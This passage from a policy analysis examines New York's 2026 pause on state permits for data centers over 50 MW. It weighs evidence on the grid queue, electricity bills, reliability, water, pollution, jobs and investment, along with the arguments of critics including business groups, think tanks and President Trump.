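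| New York State Senate | June 2026 | 28 | 9,682 | Large data centers |
| de Boer | June 2026 | 24 | 9,000 | Data centers |

The order therefore probably overstates data center requests by around 2,000 MW. Even 9,400 MW, though, would be nearly 30 percent of the state's record summer demand of roughly 33,000 MW. The requests are also geographically concentrated. St. Lawrence County, on the Canadian border, has 11 entries totaling 5,233 MW, more than a third of the whole queue.

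### Why many of these projects will never be built

Very little of this kind of demand has materialized so far. About 500 MW of large loads, mostly cryptocurrency mines, began operating in New York in the past decade, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) by NYISO MMU, the independent monitor of the state's wholesale electricity market. Developers applied to connect more than 16 times that amount in 2025 alone.

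The queue had six projects totaling 1,045 MW in 2022. In July 2025, when it had reached 6,055 MW, NYISO expected at most 2,500 to 4,000 MW of the new demand to be on the system by 2035. The queue has more than doubled since then, but that is weak evidence that the demand on the system by 2035 will double too.

A developer can join the queue before it has a tenant, zoning approval or financing, and the PSC warned that some requests may duplicate each other. In Texas, where large-load requests reached 226 GW, many appeared to be "phantom" loads from companies considering several sites, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. New York's list doesn't show which requests are duplicates. For example, Globe Digital Holdings filed three 200 MW applications on the same day for connections near Niagara Falls. These could be three phases of one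 campus or three alternatives for a single building.

The dates developers give are also unreliable. A 162 MW request at the substation beside Lansing's old coal plant lists a service date of August 2026, although TeraWulf had not yet given the town a full plan for its data center there. In East Fishkill, the 1 Gig Data Center was still in the queue at the end of May but had left it by the town's vote on June 25. Its withdrawal removed 1,000 MW, twice the combined total of all the large loads that opened in a decade.

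Power plant developers, who have used a similar queue for longer, often withdraw projects. NYSRC reports that 285 generation and storage projects had withdrawn from NYISO's newer group-study process by May 31, leaving 88. Data center developers may behave differently, since they often have more money and face fewer regulatory hurdles.

Projects that never open can still cost customers money. NYISO's Market Monitoring Unit explains that if grid planners leave uncertain projects out of their forecasts, the state may run short of power when some of them open, but if planners include them, NYISO may pay to keep old plants running or to build new ones for demand that never comes. Ordinary customers would bear that cost.

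Hochul's concern about speculation is therefore well founded, but pausing DEC permits does little to address it. Speculative developers keep their place in the queue during the pause and spend almost nothing, while serious developers that have bought land keep paying for it. Deposits would better separate the two groups. NYSEIA, the trade association for New York's solar industry, told the PSC that solar developers must first pay 25 percent of the estimated cost of a grid upgrade and later the other 75 percent, and that they lose their place if they miss a payment.

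### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

In April 2026, New Yorkers paid 56 percent more per kilowatt-hour of electricity than the national average, according to figures Leib cites from the Empire Center, a think tank. Data centers can't be the main cause of the higher price, since the large loads that opened over the past decade equal less than 2 percent of the state's peak demand.

Weather and fuel have a much larger effect from month to month. NYISO's real-time wholesale price averaged $141 per megawatt-hour in January 2026, during a long cold spell, and about $30 to $40 in early April, according to NYSRC. Roughly the same data centers were running in both months. Energy Central's *New York Utility Says Queue for Large Power Users Has Tripled* also reports that National Grid blames rising bills mainly on modernizing the grid, parts of which are nearly a century old. The company ties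 some of that work to new demand, so data centers may still account for part of the increase.

The best New York study is of cryptocurrency mining. The economists Matteo Benetton, Giovanni Compiani and Adair Morse estimated that mining had added more than $200 million a year to the electricity bills of upstate households and small businesses. That would be around 1 percent of the well over $20 billion New Yorkers spend on electricity each year, but the mining industry was a fraction of the size of what developers now propose.

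#### Evidence from other states

The clearest recent evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, the grid operator for an area from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. Its market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of a recent auction's $16.4 billion in charges to data centers, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. That is 38 percent, or about $94 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

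Other studies found lower or unchanged bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared states from 2019 to 2024 and found that average electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. This is probably because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. The study covered all growth in demand, not just growth from data centers.

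Virginia's legislative auditors found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centers there were paying their share under existing rates. But they projected that growth in the industry could add $14 to $37 a month, after inflation, to a typical household's power costs by 2040. Virginia has far more data centers than any other state, so the first finding is good evidence that a large industry does not have to raise bills. The projection is less certain because it depends on how many centers companies build and what new power plants cost.

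These results are compatible because a new customer helps cover fixed costs when the grid has power to spare, but pushes prices up when it doesn't. New York is now closer to the second situation. The NYISO MMU thinks developers might keep building data centers even when prices are high enough to signal a shortage of power plants. Households would then compete for electricity with companies that care much less about the price.

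A small increase in the average wholesale price of electricity would be expensive in total but hard for any one household to notice. New York uses about 150 million megawatt-hours a year, so an increase of $1 per megawatt-hour would cost customers about $150 million a year. A household using 600 kilowatt-hours a month would pay 60 cents more each month.

#### Would a pause help?

The risk to bills is a good reason to change the rates and contracts that the PSC controls. The case for pausing first is that a data center may run for decades, so the state should settle the terms before a large one connects. But utilities can still sign connection agreements during the pause, so a developer could lock in today's terms. That would be nearly the opposite of what Hochul wanted.

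### Is the grid running short of power?

Hochul's warning about reliability has better support. NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) shows that the state's spare summer capacity fell from 2,227 MW to 417 MW within eight years. Stream's proposed data center at STAMP could use 500 MW, which would exceed the entire margin unless the state added supply.

So far, though, the margin has evidently shrunk mainly because power plants closed. Since 2019 New York has lost 4.4 GW of generating capacity and added 2.9 GW. That net loss of 1.5 GW is close to the margin's decline of about 1.8 GW, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

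Data centers matter more in NYISO's long-range forecasts. In its plan for 2025 to 2034, NYISO (2025) named the growth of large loads as one of three main threats, along with aging power plants and a lack of new plants that can run on demand. In a draft of the plan quoted by Smart Cities Dive, NYISO warned of "an era of profound reliability challenges". NYISO also said that public policies, supply chains and equipment costs were making new supply harder to build.

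NYISO warned that the grid could become less secure in New York City as early as summer 2026 and on Long Island in summer 2027. The May queue had no project in the city and only one on Long Island, a 177 MW request in Brookhaven, so the order does little for the places with the most urgent shortages. Some projects in the lower Hudson Valley could still add to the strain downstate.

Winter is a growing concern because demand for heating is rising and gas plants can run short of fuel in severe cold. A data center that runs around the clock adds to demand on a January night, when solar panels produce nothing. It would do much less harm if it could cut its use for a few hours in an emergency. According to the NYISO MMU, the developers of most large loads in the queue have said they don't plan to make such cuts or to build their own generation.

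The monitor also found a gap in the rules. A cryptocurrency mine can pass its grid study by promising to shut down when demand is high. If the owner later converts it to a business that can't shut down as easily, it is unclear whether anyone has to study the effect on the grid again. Vulcan's plan to switch from cryptocurrency mining to AI on Seneca Lake closely fits this case.

The monitor recommends that NYISO publish how much inflexible demand each part of the grid can take before becoming unreliable. Utilities and the state could then limit new connections or attach conditions. The monitor also recommends faster and cheaper connections for customers who agree to cut their use, and a new study if they later withdraw that promise. These permanent rules would target the problem by location. A statewide permit pause applies equally to sites with and without plenty of power nearby, and adds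 no new supply.

Only one of the 51 large-load projects in the spring queue was under construction, so few were about to open within a year or two. A pause could have helped if several had been.

### How much water do they use?

A data center's water use depends mostly on how it gets rid of heat. Nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Evaporative cooling removes this heat by evaporating about 1.5 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour. A closed loop recirculates the same fluid, and fans or chillers release the heat to the outside air.

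| Cooling at a 50 MW data center running at full power | Water used per day |
|---|---|
| Evaporation removes all the heat | About 470,000 gallons |
| Average rate for American data centers in 2023 | About 120,000 gallons |
| Closed loop cooled by outside air | Almost none after filling |

The first row is calculated from the physics of evaporation and leaves out the water operators flush through the system to remove minerals. The second uses Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 estimates that American data centers consumed 66 billion liters of water on site and 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023. The average is much lower than the figure for full evaporation because many centers use outside air or chillers for at least part of the year.

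The often-quoted figure of 5 million gallons a day for a hyperscale center is therefore misleading for a site near the order's threshold. By the same arithmetic, a center would use that much only if it ran at more than 500 MW and removed all its heat by evaporation. Virginia's auditors found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more.

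Hochul's concern about water is reasonable for particular sites, especially where a large center would draw on a small town's supply or a stressed aquifer. DEC permitting is the right tool for addressing it, because DEC already reviews withdrawals and discharges. But that also weakens the argument for a pause, since DEC could have refused a harmful withdrawal or required closed-loop cooling without stopping every other application. The order treats a center that evaporates 470,000 gallons a day the same as one that takes no cooling water.

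Air cooling saves water but usually uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, particularly on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity. A sensible standard would consider water and electricity together. That is a better reason for the state's environmental review than for holding up permits in the meantime.

### Air pollution and noise

Diesel backup generators cause most of the air pollution at a typical data center. Federal limits allow many large emergency generators to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. Nitrogen oxides help form smog. At that rate, 50 MW of generators would emit about 7 tons a year if tested at full power for 20 hours, and about 176 tons if run for 500 hours. Upstate, a site that could emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year generally needs a Title V permit. The same capacity of generators meeting the strictest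 federal standard would emit less than 20 tons in 500 hours.

Backup generators usually emit far less than their permits allow, because long power failures are rare. Virginia's auditors concluded that the generators contributed relatively little to regional air pollution. Neighbors of a site with hundreds of generators could still breathe a good deal of exhaust on test days or during a blackout.

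Power plants that run constantly are a bigger concern. Hochul wants data centers to supply their own power or pay more for it, and for many developers the quickest way to supply their own is to burn gas on site. A policy meant to protect household bills could increase pollution for people living nearby unless the state requires clean power.

Data centers can also increase emissions elsewhere by keeping old power plants running. During a heat wave in June 2025, old gas turbines produced about 2.5 percent of the electricity from New York City's power plants but 28 percent of the plants' nitrogen oxide emissions, according to NYISO. DEC's permit for a data center would not control those emissions.

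Noise is a common complaint because cooling fans run day and night. Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a bank of fans that produces 85 decibels at 50 feet would produce about 50 decibels half a mile away if nothing blocked the sound. That is roughly the level of a quiet conversation, but it could be very noticeable on a rural night. Virginia's auditors found that most data centers did not cause noise problems, but that a constant hum troubled people near some of them. They recommended that the state let local governments require sound studies before approving a project.

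Towns in New York can limit data center noise through site plan review. DEC considers noise in environmental reviews but has no general noise permit to withhold. The pause gives towns more time to write limits, though they can already get that time by adopting their own moratoriums.

### How many permanent jobs do they bring?

Data centers employ few people for the power they use. Virginia's auditors estimated that a typical 250,000-square-foot center has about 50 full-time workers. Cuddy & Feder's rule of thumb is that 50 MW takes up at least 150,000 square feet, so such a building might use about 83 MW, which works out to 0.6 jobs per megawatt. AI centers pack more power into the same space, so they could have fewer jobs per megawatt.

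Micron has promised about 9,000 permanent jobs at four chip factories near Syracuse. If the two factories in the queue account for half of those jobs, they would provide about 4.3 jobs per megawatt, roughly seven times as many as data centers. This comparison relies on Micron's promise about factories that will take many years to complete, but the gap is large enough to support the PSC's plan to treat data centers and manufacturers differently.

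The auditors found that construction of a typical project employs about 1,500 workers at its busiest, which is why the building trades objected to the pause. Low permanent employment is a good reason to question tax breaks, as Hochul has done, but not to hold up a water or air permit, because a business doesn't harm anyone simply by employing few people.

### Were the state's rules unready?

When the PSC opened its case on electricity in February, it had not yet defined a "large load" or decided how to sort data centers from other customers. NYSEIA pointed out that New York had no clear method for calculating how much a new customer raises the cost of everyone else's power supply. The association thought dividing the cost of wires would be comparatively easy, since New York already does this for solar projects.

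*NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process* (McManus, 2026) describes changes that the grid operator had also proposed by early February. In June, federal regulators gave NYISO 30 days to report on how it would ensure enough power for existing and new large loads. The report was due on July 20, six days after Hochul signed the order.

DEC was better prepared because it already had permit programs for air, water and wetlands. Its rules may need updating for an industry that can change its cooling design or add generators quickly, but the largest gaps were in rules that DEC doesn't write.

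The pause is therefore most useful when a project could otherwise have obtained its permits and connected to the grid within a year or two, before the PSC finished its work. STAMP is the clearest example. For most other projects in the queue, the lack of a tenant, zoning approval or grid connection would probably have caused a longer delay than the order does.

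## Objections from business groups and think tanks

Business groups were already opposing a statewide moratorium two months before Hochul imposed one. They had good grounds for saying that New York could write new rules without stopping permits. There is much less evidence for their warnings about lost jobs and investment. None of the critics seems to have published an estimate of these losses for New York and explained how it was calculated, and as of early December 2026 no developer appears to have announced that it was leaving the state because of the order.

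### Who objected

Twenty-one organizations signed the Capital Region Chamber's *Memo in Opposition to S9144 A10141 data center moratorium* (2026), a joint statement from May against the original three-year bill. They included the Business Council of New York State, several regional chambers of commerce and the Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Tech:NYC, which represents Meta and Google, among others, also signed. After the order, it told WAMC that twelve months was "far too long", though it appreciated Hochul's approach to energy demand and local effects.

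Three of the signers would gain from higher electricity demand, regardless of the effect on household bills. National Grid earns a regulated return on the lines and substations it builds, Constellation owns nuclear plants in the state, and the Independent Power Producers of New York represents power plant owners.

Construction groups objected because data centers employ their members. The groups included the plumbers' union, the New York Building Congress, the Long Island Contractors' Association, and Local 43 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) in Central New York.

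The think tanks that objected mostly favor free markets or faster adoption of technology. The Manhattan Institute, which describes itself as a free-market think tank, publishes City Journal, which ran *New York's Data Center Moratorium is a Huge Mistake* (2026). The R Street Institute also favors free markets. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2026), studies technology policy, and its donors have included large technology companies. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, supported the moratorium. Its *Economic Liberties Applauds New York State Data Center Moratorium* (2026) accused technology companies of securing "enormous public benefits" in closed negotiations while residents absorbed the costs.

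Businesses were also divided. Nearly 500 small businesses, including inns, a vineyard and a music store, signed a letter backing the three-year moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *Nearly 500 NY Small Businesses Back Statewide Moratorium on AI Data Centers*. They expected data centers to bring a brief surge in construction work followed by very few permanent jobs. Even the New York Building Congress acknowledged in *NY Building Congress, Contractors Decry Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that "some business organizations" had embraced the order.

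### Lost jobs, investment and tax revenue

Marc Herbst, who directs the Long Island Contractors' Association, said the pause meant that "real work disappears for our members", according to WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026). The largest claim about jobs came from the New York Building Congress, whose *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) said "tens of thousands" were at stake but gave no source or time period.

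That number can be checked against the Virginia auditors' figures for a typical data center, which are about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and 50 permanent employees. The table applies these figures to New York, assuming that each building uses 83 MW, that 1,500 people work on it for 18 months, and that developers spread construction evenly over nine years.

| | 4,000 MW built by 2035 | 9,400 MW built by 2035 |
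|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 48 | 113 |
| Construction jobs at any one time | About 12,000 | About 28,000 |
| Permanent jobs once all are open | About 2,400 | About 5,700 |

The first column uses the high end of NYISO's 2025 forecast for new large loads, and the second assumes that developers build every data center that appears to be in the queue. The estimate is generous because it assumes the busiest period lasts 18 months and AI centers fit more power into each building, but it leaves out jobs at suppliers. "Tens of thousands" of jobs is possible if developers build nearly everything they have asked to connect, or if the Building Congress counted suppliers' workers or added up jobs on successive projects. That figure isn't a reasonable estimate of how many jobs a one-year pause would eliminate.

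The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *State Bill of Shame* (2026) argued against the three-year bill partly on the grounds that the industry pays blue-collar workers more than $200,000 a year. The national median pay for electricians was about $62,000 in 2024, though some may earn more than $200,000 with heavy overtime on a rushed project.

The most often repeated investment figure is $10 billion. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) uses it in the headline but reports that much of that pipeline is still in the early stages. The harm depends mostly on whether companies wait or leave. If they spent the $10 billion one year late, its present value at a 7 percent discount rate would fall by about $650 million. If they built in another state instead, New York would lose all of the spending, but New Yorkers would lose less than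 $10 billion because much of the money would have gone to chip makers and equipment suppliers elsewhere.

NetChoice's *New York Chooses Stagnation Over Smart Data Center Policy* offers Louisiana as an example of what New York is giving up. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, credits data center projects there with more than $1.6 billion in contracts for local businesses and more than $1 billion in commitments for roads and water systems. It doesn't name the projects or say how many years the spending covers. The contract figure is also gross spending, which includes money for materials from outside the state. Under its Community Investment Framework, New York would ask developers of 1,000 MW for at least $1 billion, which is similar in scale to the Louisiana commitments for roads and water systems.

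It is unclear whether the moratorium will raise or lower tax revenue. Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026) reports that Stream wants $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions for its $19 billion data center at the STAMP industrial park, half from the state and half from local government. At an 8 percent tax rate, the exemptions would cover about $17.9 billion of purchases, or nearly the whole project. Other accounts give $462.5 million, probably for a smaller version of the project.

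At Virginia's ratios, a 500 MW, 2.2-million-square-foot project would have 300 to 440 permanent jobs, and the exemptions would come to $3.3 million to $4.8 million per job. Stream might still bring in more than it cost the public, since it could make payments to local governments and its workers would pay income tax. But critics who count the taxes New York might lose should also account for the taxes it would waive. Hochul made the same point on July 16, when she said she disagreed with "handing over taxpayer dollars without conditions".

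### Moving to other states

Stacey Sikes, acting president of the Long Island Association, a business group, said the race for AI "will not pause for New York" and that investment would go elsewhere (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Thompson Hine, a law firm that advises developers, thinks companies have "ample regional alternatives" because New York hosts few hyperscale centers compared with Virginia or Texas.

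The same fact limits how much damage the order can do nationally. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, warned against pushing investment overseas, but a developer who can't build near Buffalo is much more likely to look at Ohio or Texas than at another country. Foley & Lardner's *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium* predicts a limited immediate effect on national growth and describes the example New York sets for other states as more significant.

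R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* goes further and suggests that AI companies might sell worse products in New York or add surcharges there. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that the companies will leave. They can move their data centers out of state because a center in Pennsylvania can serve New Yorkers over fiber-optic cable. A few uses need computers close by, but most of those run in centers below the moratorium's 50 MW threshold.

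New York was also losing this competition before July. Bisnow cites a report by the real estate firm JLL that ranks the state's commercial electricity rate second-highest in North America, and an earlier Bisnow article puts the rate at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 100 MW data center running all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds $8.8 million to its annual bill. A rate five cents lower would save $44 million a year, and over 20 years that probably matters more to a developer than waiting 12 months for a permit. However, large customers often pay less than the commercial average, and some developers evidently want upstate hydropower enough to accept other disadvantages.

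City Journal conceded much of this in June, when it called New York "an unattractive locale for hyperscalers" because of its expensive land, labor and electricity and its hostile regulation. It mainly objected then to the bill, whose 20 MW and 5 MW thresholds would cover smaller centers that process data near users, which the order does not cover.

### Would emissions simply move?

IBEW Local 43's *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation* argues that blocking data centers in New York would push them to states that have weaker environmental standards and use more fossil fuel. Demand for computing would remain, so total emissions could rise.

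Average emission rates support the union. In 2022, power generation emitted roughly 275 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in upstate New York and about 770 in most of Texas, according to federal data. At those rates, a 100 MW data center would cause about 120,000 tons of emissions a year upstate and 337,000 tons in Texas.

But a new data center's effect on emissions depends on which power plants increase their output to supply it, not on the grid's average. Upstate dams and nuclear reactors already produce about as much as they can, so the extra power would usually come from gas plants, as it would in Texas. Most of the difference in emissions between the two states would then disappear. The difference would remain if the developer paid for new clean power or built in a part of northern New York where wind power sometimes goes unused for lack of transmission lines.

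Another advantage of New York is that most of its power plants must buy allowances under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which limits carbon dioxide from power plants in several northeastern states, while Texas has no such limit. The union's argument is therefore plausible over the long run, but it is strongest for data centers that meet the kind of clean energy requirement that the bill contains and business groups oppose. Rejecting a site does spare nearby residents local air pollution, because backup generators emit exhaust wherever the data center is built.

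### Do large customers lower everyone's bills?

The joint memo's main economic argument is that a large customer spreads a utility's fixed costs over more sales. It also states that developers, not other customers, pay for the equipment that connects them. The Building Congress similarly warned that if data centers don't come, "everyday New Yorkers" will pay a larger share of the cost of modernizing the grid.

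The memo is right about fixed costs and mostly right about local equipment, but it leaves out regional transmission and the price of power. Even a small rise in that price could outweigh the benefit. As a hypothetical example, suppose a 200 MW data center pays $20 million a year toward lines that its utility has already built. New York uses about 150 million megawatt-hours a year, so if the center's demand raised the average wholesale price by 13 cents per megawatt-hour, customers across the state would pay about $20 million more, which would cancel the gain. Wholesale prices were at least $30 in early 2026, so 13 cents is less than half of one percent. The benefit would also go to one utility's territory, while the higher price would spread much further.

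The Building Congress also treats a possible saving on bills as money New Yorkers already have. A one-year pause delays that saving only if the data center would have opened during that year, and it doesn't by itself raise anyone's bill.

The memo also cites data centers' past efficiency gains, noting that their electricity use rose 6 percent from 2010 to 2018 while their computing output rose 550 percent. Those figures end just before the AI boom. American data centers more than doubled their electricity use between 2018 and 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

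#### Blaming state energy policy instead

City Journal argues that data centers are a scapegoat for high energy prices caused by state policy. Its June article attributes between 5 and 10 percent of customers' monthly bills to the state's 2019 climate law. Ken Girardin, a Manhattan Institute fellow, made the same case in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hochul's Halt of Data Center Construction in New York*, and also blamed the 2021 closure of the Indian Point nuclear plant and the state's resistance to gas pipelines.

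Girardin is right that data centers didn't cause today's prices. Indian Point's two reactors supplied about 2,000 MW, close to half of the generating capacity New York has lost since 2019. The climate law explains less of the high prices, since New Yorkers pay about 56 percent more per kilowatt-hour than the national average and a climate-law charge of 5 to 10 percent of the bill would account for roughly 14 to 28 percent of that gap.

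City Journal calls New York's unwillingness to expand electricity supply "the binding constraint". If that is so, each large customer that connects before supply grows makes the shortage worse, which weakens the argument against a temporary pause.

### Could the state have written rules without a pause?

This objection has the widest support, and many who raised it agreed with Hochul about the problems. Castro wanted government to "move faster to establish sensible rules" instead of making industry slow down. In the IBEW letter, Alan Marzullo wrote that New York already has environmental review, permits, utility oversight and local zoning. Sikes told WinBuzzer in June that a blanket moratorium would prevent the state from judging projects case by case. The memo's signers proposed a broad review of energy, environmental and economic questions through the PSC's existing case.

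Hochul had sounded much like these critics less than seven weeks before she imposed the pause. On May 29, French (2026) reported in *New York's governor doesn't support statewide data center moratorium* that she preferred her own plan to make data centers pay for energy upgrades and considered siting "a local decision".

After the signing, Hochul said state agencies needed time to develop a framework. Randolph independently gives a similar explanation, that many regulators were unprepared for the scale and speed at which the newest centers are arriving. Hochul's office also told Hughes and Chayes that the order was less sweeping than critics suggested, because the 50 MW threshold spares smaller centers while covering most of the data center proposals waiting for a grid connection.

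None of this fully answers the objection, because agencies can write rules while they process permits. A better defense, which Lansing officials gave for their own proposed pause, is that developers hurry when they expect stricter rules. Marzullo himself warned that a moratorium would encourage projects "to rush through development before restrictions take effect". New rules without a moratorium would create the same incentive, and a pause removes it for the permits it covers. But Hochul's pause doesn't cover grid connections, where the financial terms matter most. She could have addressed electricity bills more directly by asking the PSC for temporary rules on deposits and contracts while DEC kept deciding permits.

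NetChoice's alternative is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the Trump administration secured from large technology companies. The companies promised to cover the full cost of their power and infrastructure. A pledge can take effect quickly, but New York would still need a tariff or contract to enforce it. The state would also have to decide what "full cost" includes, which is one of the questions before the PSC.

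Other states have adopted binding rules without a moratorium. New Jersey, for example, created a separate rate-setting process for data centers in July. In *Assemblyman Gray Calls on the Governor to Veto A11560*, published by the New York State Assembly, Scott Gray, the senior Republican on the Assembly's energy committee, similarly pointed to other governors' actions as the responsible path.

#### Is the pause indefinite?

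NetChoice called the order an "effectively indefinite permit freeze". "Open-ended" would be more accurate, but the alarming wording has a basis because the order does not limit the pause to a year, as Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) also notes.

City Journal similarly predicted that the bill could leave developers waiting "well into 2028" on DEC's report and the disputes that followed. The bill's pause doesn't depend on that report, so this is a prediction about how DEC would behave. It isn't unreasonable, because, as City Journal points out, regulations due in January 2024 under the climate law still hadn't appeared in June 2026, when the state had just given itself four more years.

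City Journal makes a weaker claim about labor. It says the bill would make nearly 80 percent of New York's construction workers ineligible for data center jobs because they don't belong to unions. But the bill lets developers pay prevailing wages instead of signing a union project agreement, and nonunion workers can earn those wages.

### CenterState CEO's alternative

The most developed alternative came from CenterState CEO, the main business and economic development organization in the Syracuse area. Its chief executive, Simpson (2026), in *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers*, published it on July 8, six days before the order, as a response to the legislature's bill. He called the impulse behind a one-year moratorium "logical" but wanted an explicit, enforceable framework in its place. It would have three parts:

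- **Electricity.** A new data center would add as much generating capacity as it needs or reduce other demand on the grid. It would also cut its use at peak times and in emergencies, and help pay for transmission.
- **Environment.** The state would make approval depend on power efficiency, limits on water use, carbon benchmarks and responsible land use.
- **Shared value.** Developers would give local governments, universities and small businesses access to some of their computing power, and make lasting contributions to the local tax base.

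Simpson's electricity terms are stricter than anything Hochul has imposed, since the order only asks DPS to consider similar measures. Sharing computing power is a new idea and might be worth more to a university than a one-time payment. However, AI hardware ages quickly, so an agreement would have to specify regular upgrades.

The PSC can't adopt binding rules until the environmental review ends. A framework without a pause would have let developers build under the old rules in the meantime, unless DEC and the towns attached the new conditions to each approval.

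Simpson's model is the agreement with Micron. The state had bargaining power there because its Green CHIPS law provides up to $10 billion in tax credits for chip factories, and Micron had to accept environmental and community standards to receive them. Hochul wants to repeal the data center sales tax exemption, which would save public money but give up a bargaining tool. Marzullo's letter suggests keeping incentives and tying them to wages, training and measurable local benefits.

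On July 16, two days after the signing, Simpson joined Hochul's roundtable on data centers. According to CenterState CEO's *Rob Simpson Takes Part in Gov. Kathy Hochul's Roundtable* (2026), he said New York "needs to be in the game" and urged her to repeat what the state had done with Micron. In the remarks his organization published, he did not ask her to lift the pause. According to WLEA's *Governor Hochul's Roundtable About Data Centers* (2026), Hochul held a second roundtable on July 20 with state, business and local leaders from Western New York. By then, her position and Simpson's had moved close together, since he was helping to shape the framework she was promising.

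### New York's reputation with investors

City Journal's July article argued that the decision to impose the pause mattered more than its length, because the order would signal to investors that they should "build somewhere else" even if it lasted only a few months. NetChoice and the IBEW letter both used the phrase "closed for business".

Thompson Hine agrees that the order creates uncertainty for developers. It also says that delayed projects could crowd the grid connection process when permitting resumes, a problem the advocacy groups missed. A developer might then be delayed for longer than the pause itself.

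Hochul replied that clear rules would attract companies in the long run. "They'll come back to New York on our terms," she said on July 16. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, partly supported her in Central Current's *New York paused AI data center development for a year*, arguing that states which refine their rules early can protect communities and spare developers harsher restrictions later. Sheri Bonstelle, a land use lawyer, had told Bisnow that the bill's one-year pause "provides a reasonable break".

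Hochul's promise depends on the PSC settling its charges by the time permits resume. Otherwise, developers still won't know what a project will cost. The bill adds to the uncertainty. City Journal called the order "plainly preferable" to the bill and speculated that Hochul might be using the order as cover to veto or renegotiate the bill. By December 4, she was reportedly indicating that she would sign it.

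### What companies have done since July

So far, the developers with known projects have mostly waited or carried on. Stream kept buying land at STAMP, TeraWulf submitted a new design in Lansing, and Vulcan raised nearly $40 million for its conversion on Seneca Lake. DataBank, which signed the May memo, told the Rockland County Business Journal that its expansion in Orangetown was below 50 MW and not covered. BTPM (2026) reported that the developers of a 300 MW project said on June 12, after the legislature passed the bill but before the order, that they had "every intention" to continue.

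The order can't have caused the largest known withdrawal, in East Fishkill, because that came in June, before the order was issued. The pending bill or the town's opposition might have caused it.

Technology investors haven't abandoned the region either. In October, Simpson was discussing the labor needs of a potential second major chip plant in Central New York. But the order exempts manufacturing, so the plant is weak evidence about data centers.

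Five months is too short to settle the question. Companies that drop New York from a list of possible sites don't announce it, and those that have already bought land have a strong reason to stay. The NYISO queue would provide better evidence. A wave of withdrawals, especially by developers who had already paid for land or studies, would support the critics, while a stable queue would be weaker evidence against them because waiting in it costs so little.

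## Trump's condemnation and the response outside New York

President Trump condemned the order the day after Hochul signed it and told New York to change its policy "IMMEDIATELY". As of early December 2026, no federal lawsuit, funding cut or other action against the order appears to have followed. His administration's campaign against state AI laws mostly leaves states to decide where data centers are built, and he and Hochul agree that data centers should pay for their own power. Oregon is the only other state known to have imposed a similar pause since July.

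### What Trump wrote and how Hochul replied

Trump criticized the moratorium on Truth Social on July 15, according to Reuters' *Trump criticizes New York data center moratorium* (2026). Newsquawk's *US President Trump says New York should change data center policy immediately* reproduces the whole post. Trump wrote that Hochul, "for political reasons", had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built" in the state. He called data centers "Money Machines" and the taxes and jobs they bring "LIQUID GOLD". He said that Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona and many other states were now seeking the companies, and that Democrats must not cause the country to lose data centers and AI to China.

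In the post, Trump threatened New York with lost business but not with a federal penalty. The Next Web's *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’* (2026) describes the post as a threat to other governors as much as a complaint about Hochul.

Hochul answered on X the same day, writing that if data centers were really liquid gold, "New Yorkers deserve more than scraps," and that communities powering AI should share in its success. She accepted that data centers are valuable and disputed only who gets the money. Her reply didn't address China or the risk of losing projects to other states, though she responded to the second concern the next day by predicting that companies would come back.

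### Did the order end all data center construction?

The order pauses only certain state permits for large projects, and developers who already have those permits can keep building. Even the projects on hold have not been "terminated", since DEC can take up their applications again when the state finishes its review.

Trump's claim that the moratorium was political is harder to check. The moratorium came before an election, which fits the claim, but officials can also have other reasons for adopting a popular policy.

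### Are data centers "liquid gold"?

Virginia is the best place to test the claim because it has the largest data center industry. The state's legislative auditors found that in five localities with established data center markets, the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. For a county at the top of that range, "liquid gold" is only a mild exaggeration. Virginia also waived about $928 million in sales tax for data centers in fiscal year 2023, so the state gave up revenue while some counties prospered.

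Trump predicted that other states would offer "Lower Taxes" and still collect the income. A county can benefit this way if it keeps its property tax while the state waives sales tax. This is harder in New York, where local development agencies can reduce property taxes too. Stream's request for $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions at STAMP is an example of how much revenue a state might give up.

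The claim of "Record Setting Jobs" could be true only of construction jobs. The Virginia auditors estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state, but most were in building data centers rather than running them. A state therefore needs a steady supply of new projects to keep those jobs.

The Next Web cites a July 2026 Georgia Tech study which found that metropolitan counties got most of the benefit from data centers, while rural communities hosted the buildings and absorbed higher electricity bills. Most of New York's large proposals are in rural or small-town areas upstate, so the finding supports Hochul's complaint about scraps. It is weaker support for a pause, because a state can change how it shares the money without delaying permits.

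### Are the projects going to other states?

No developer is known to have left New York because of the order. Support for data centers in the four states Trump named is also more mixed than he suggested.

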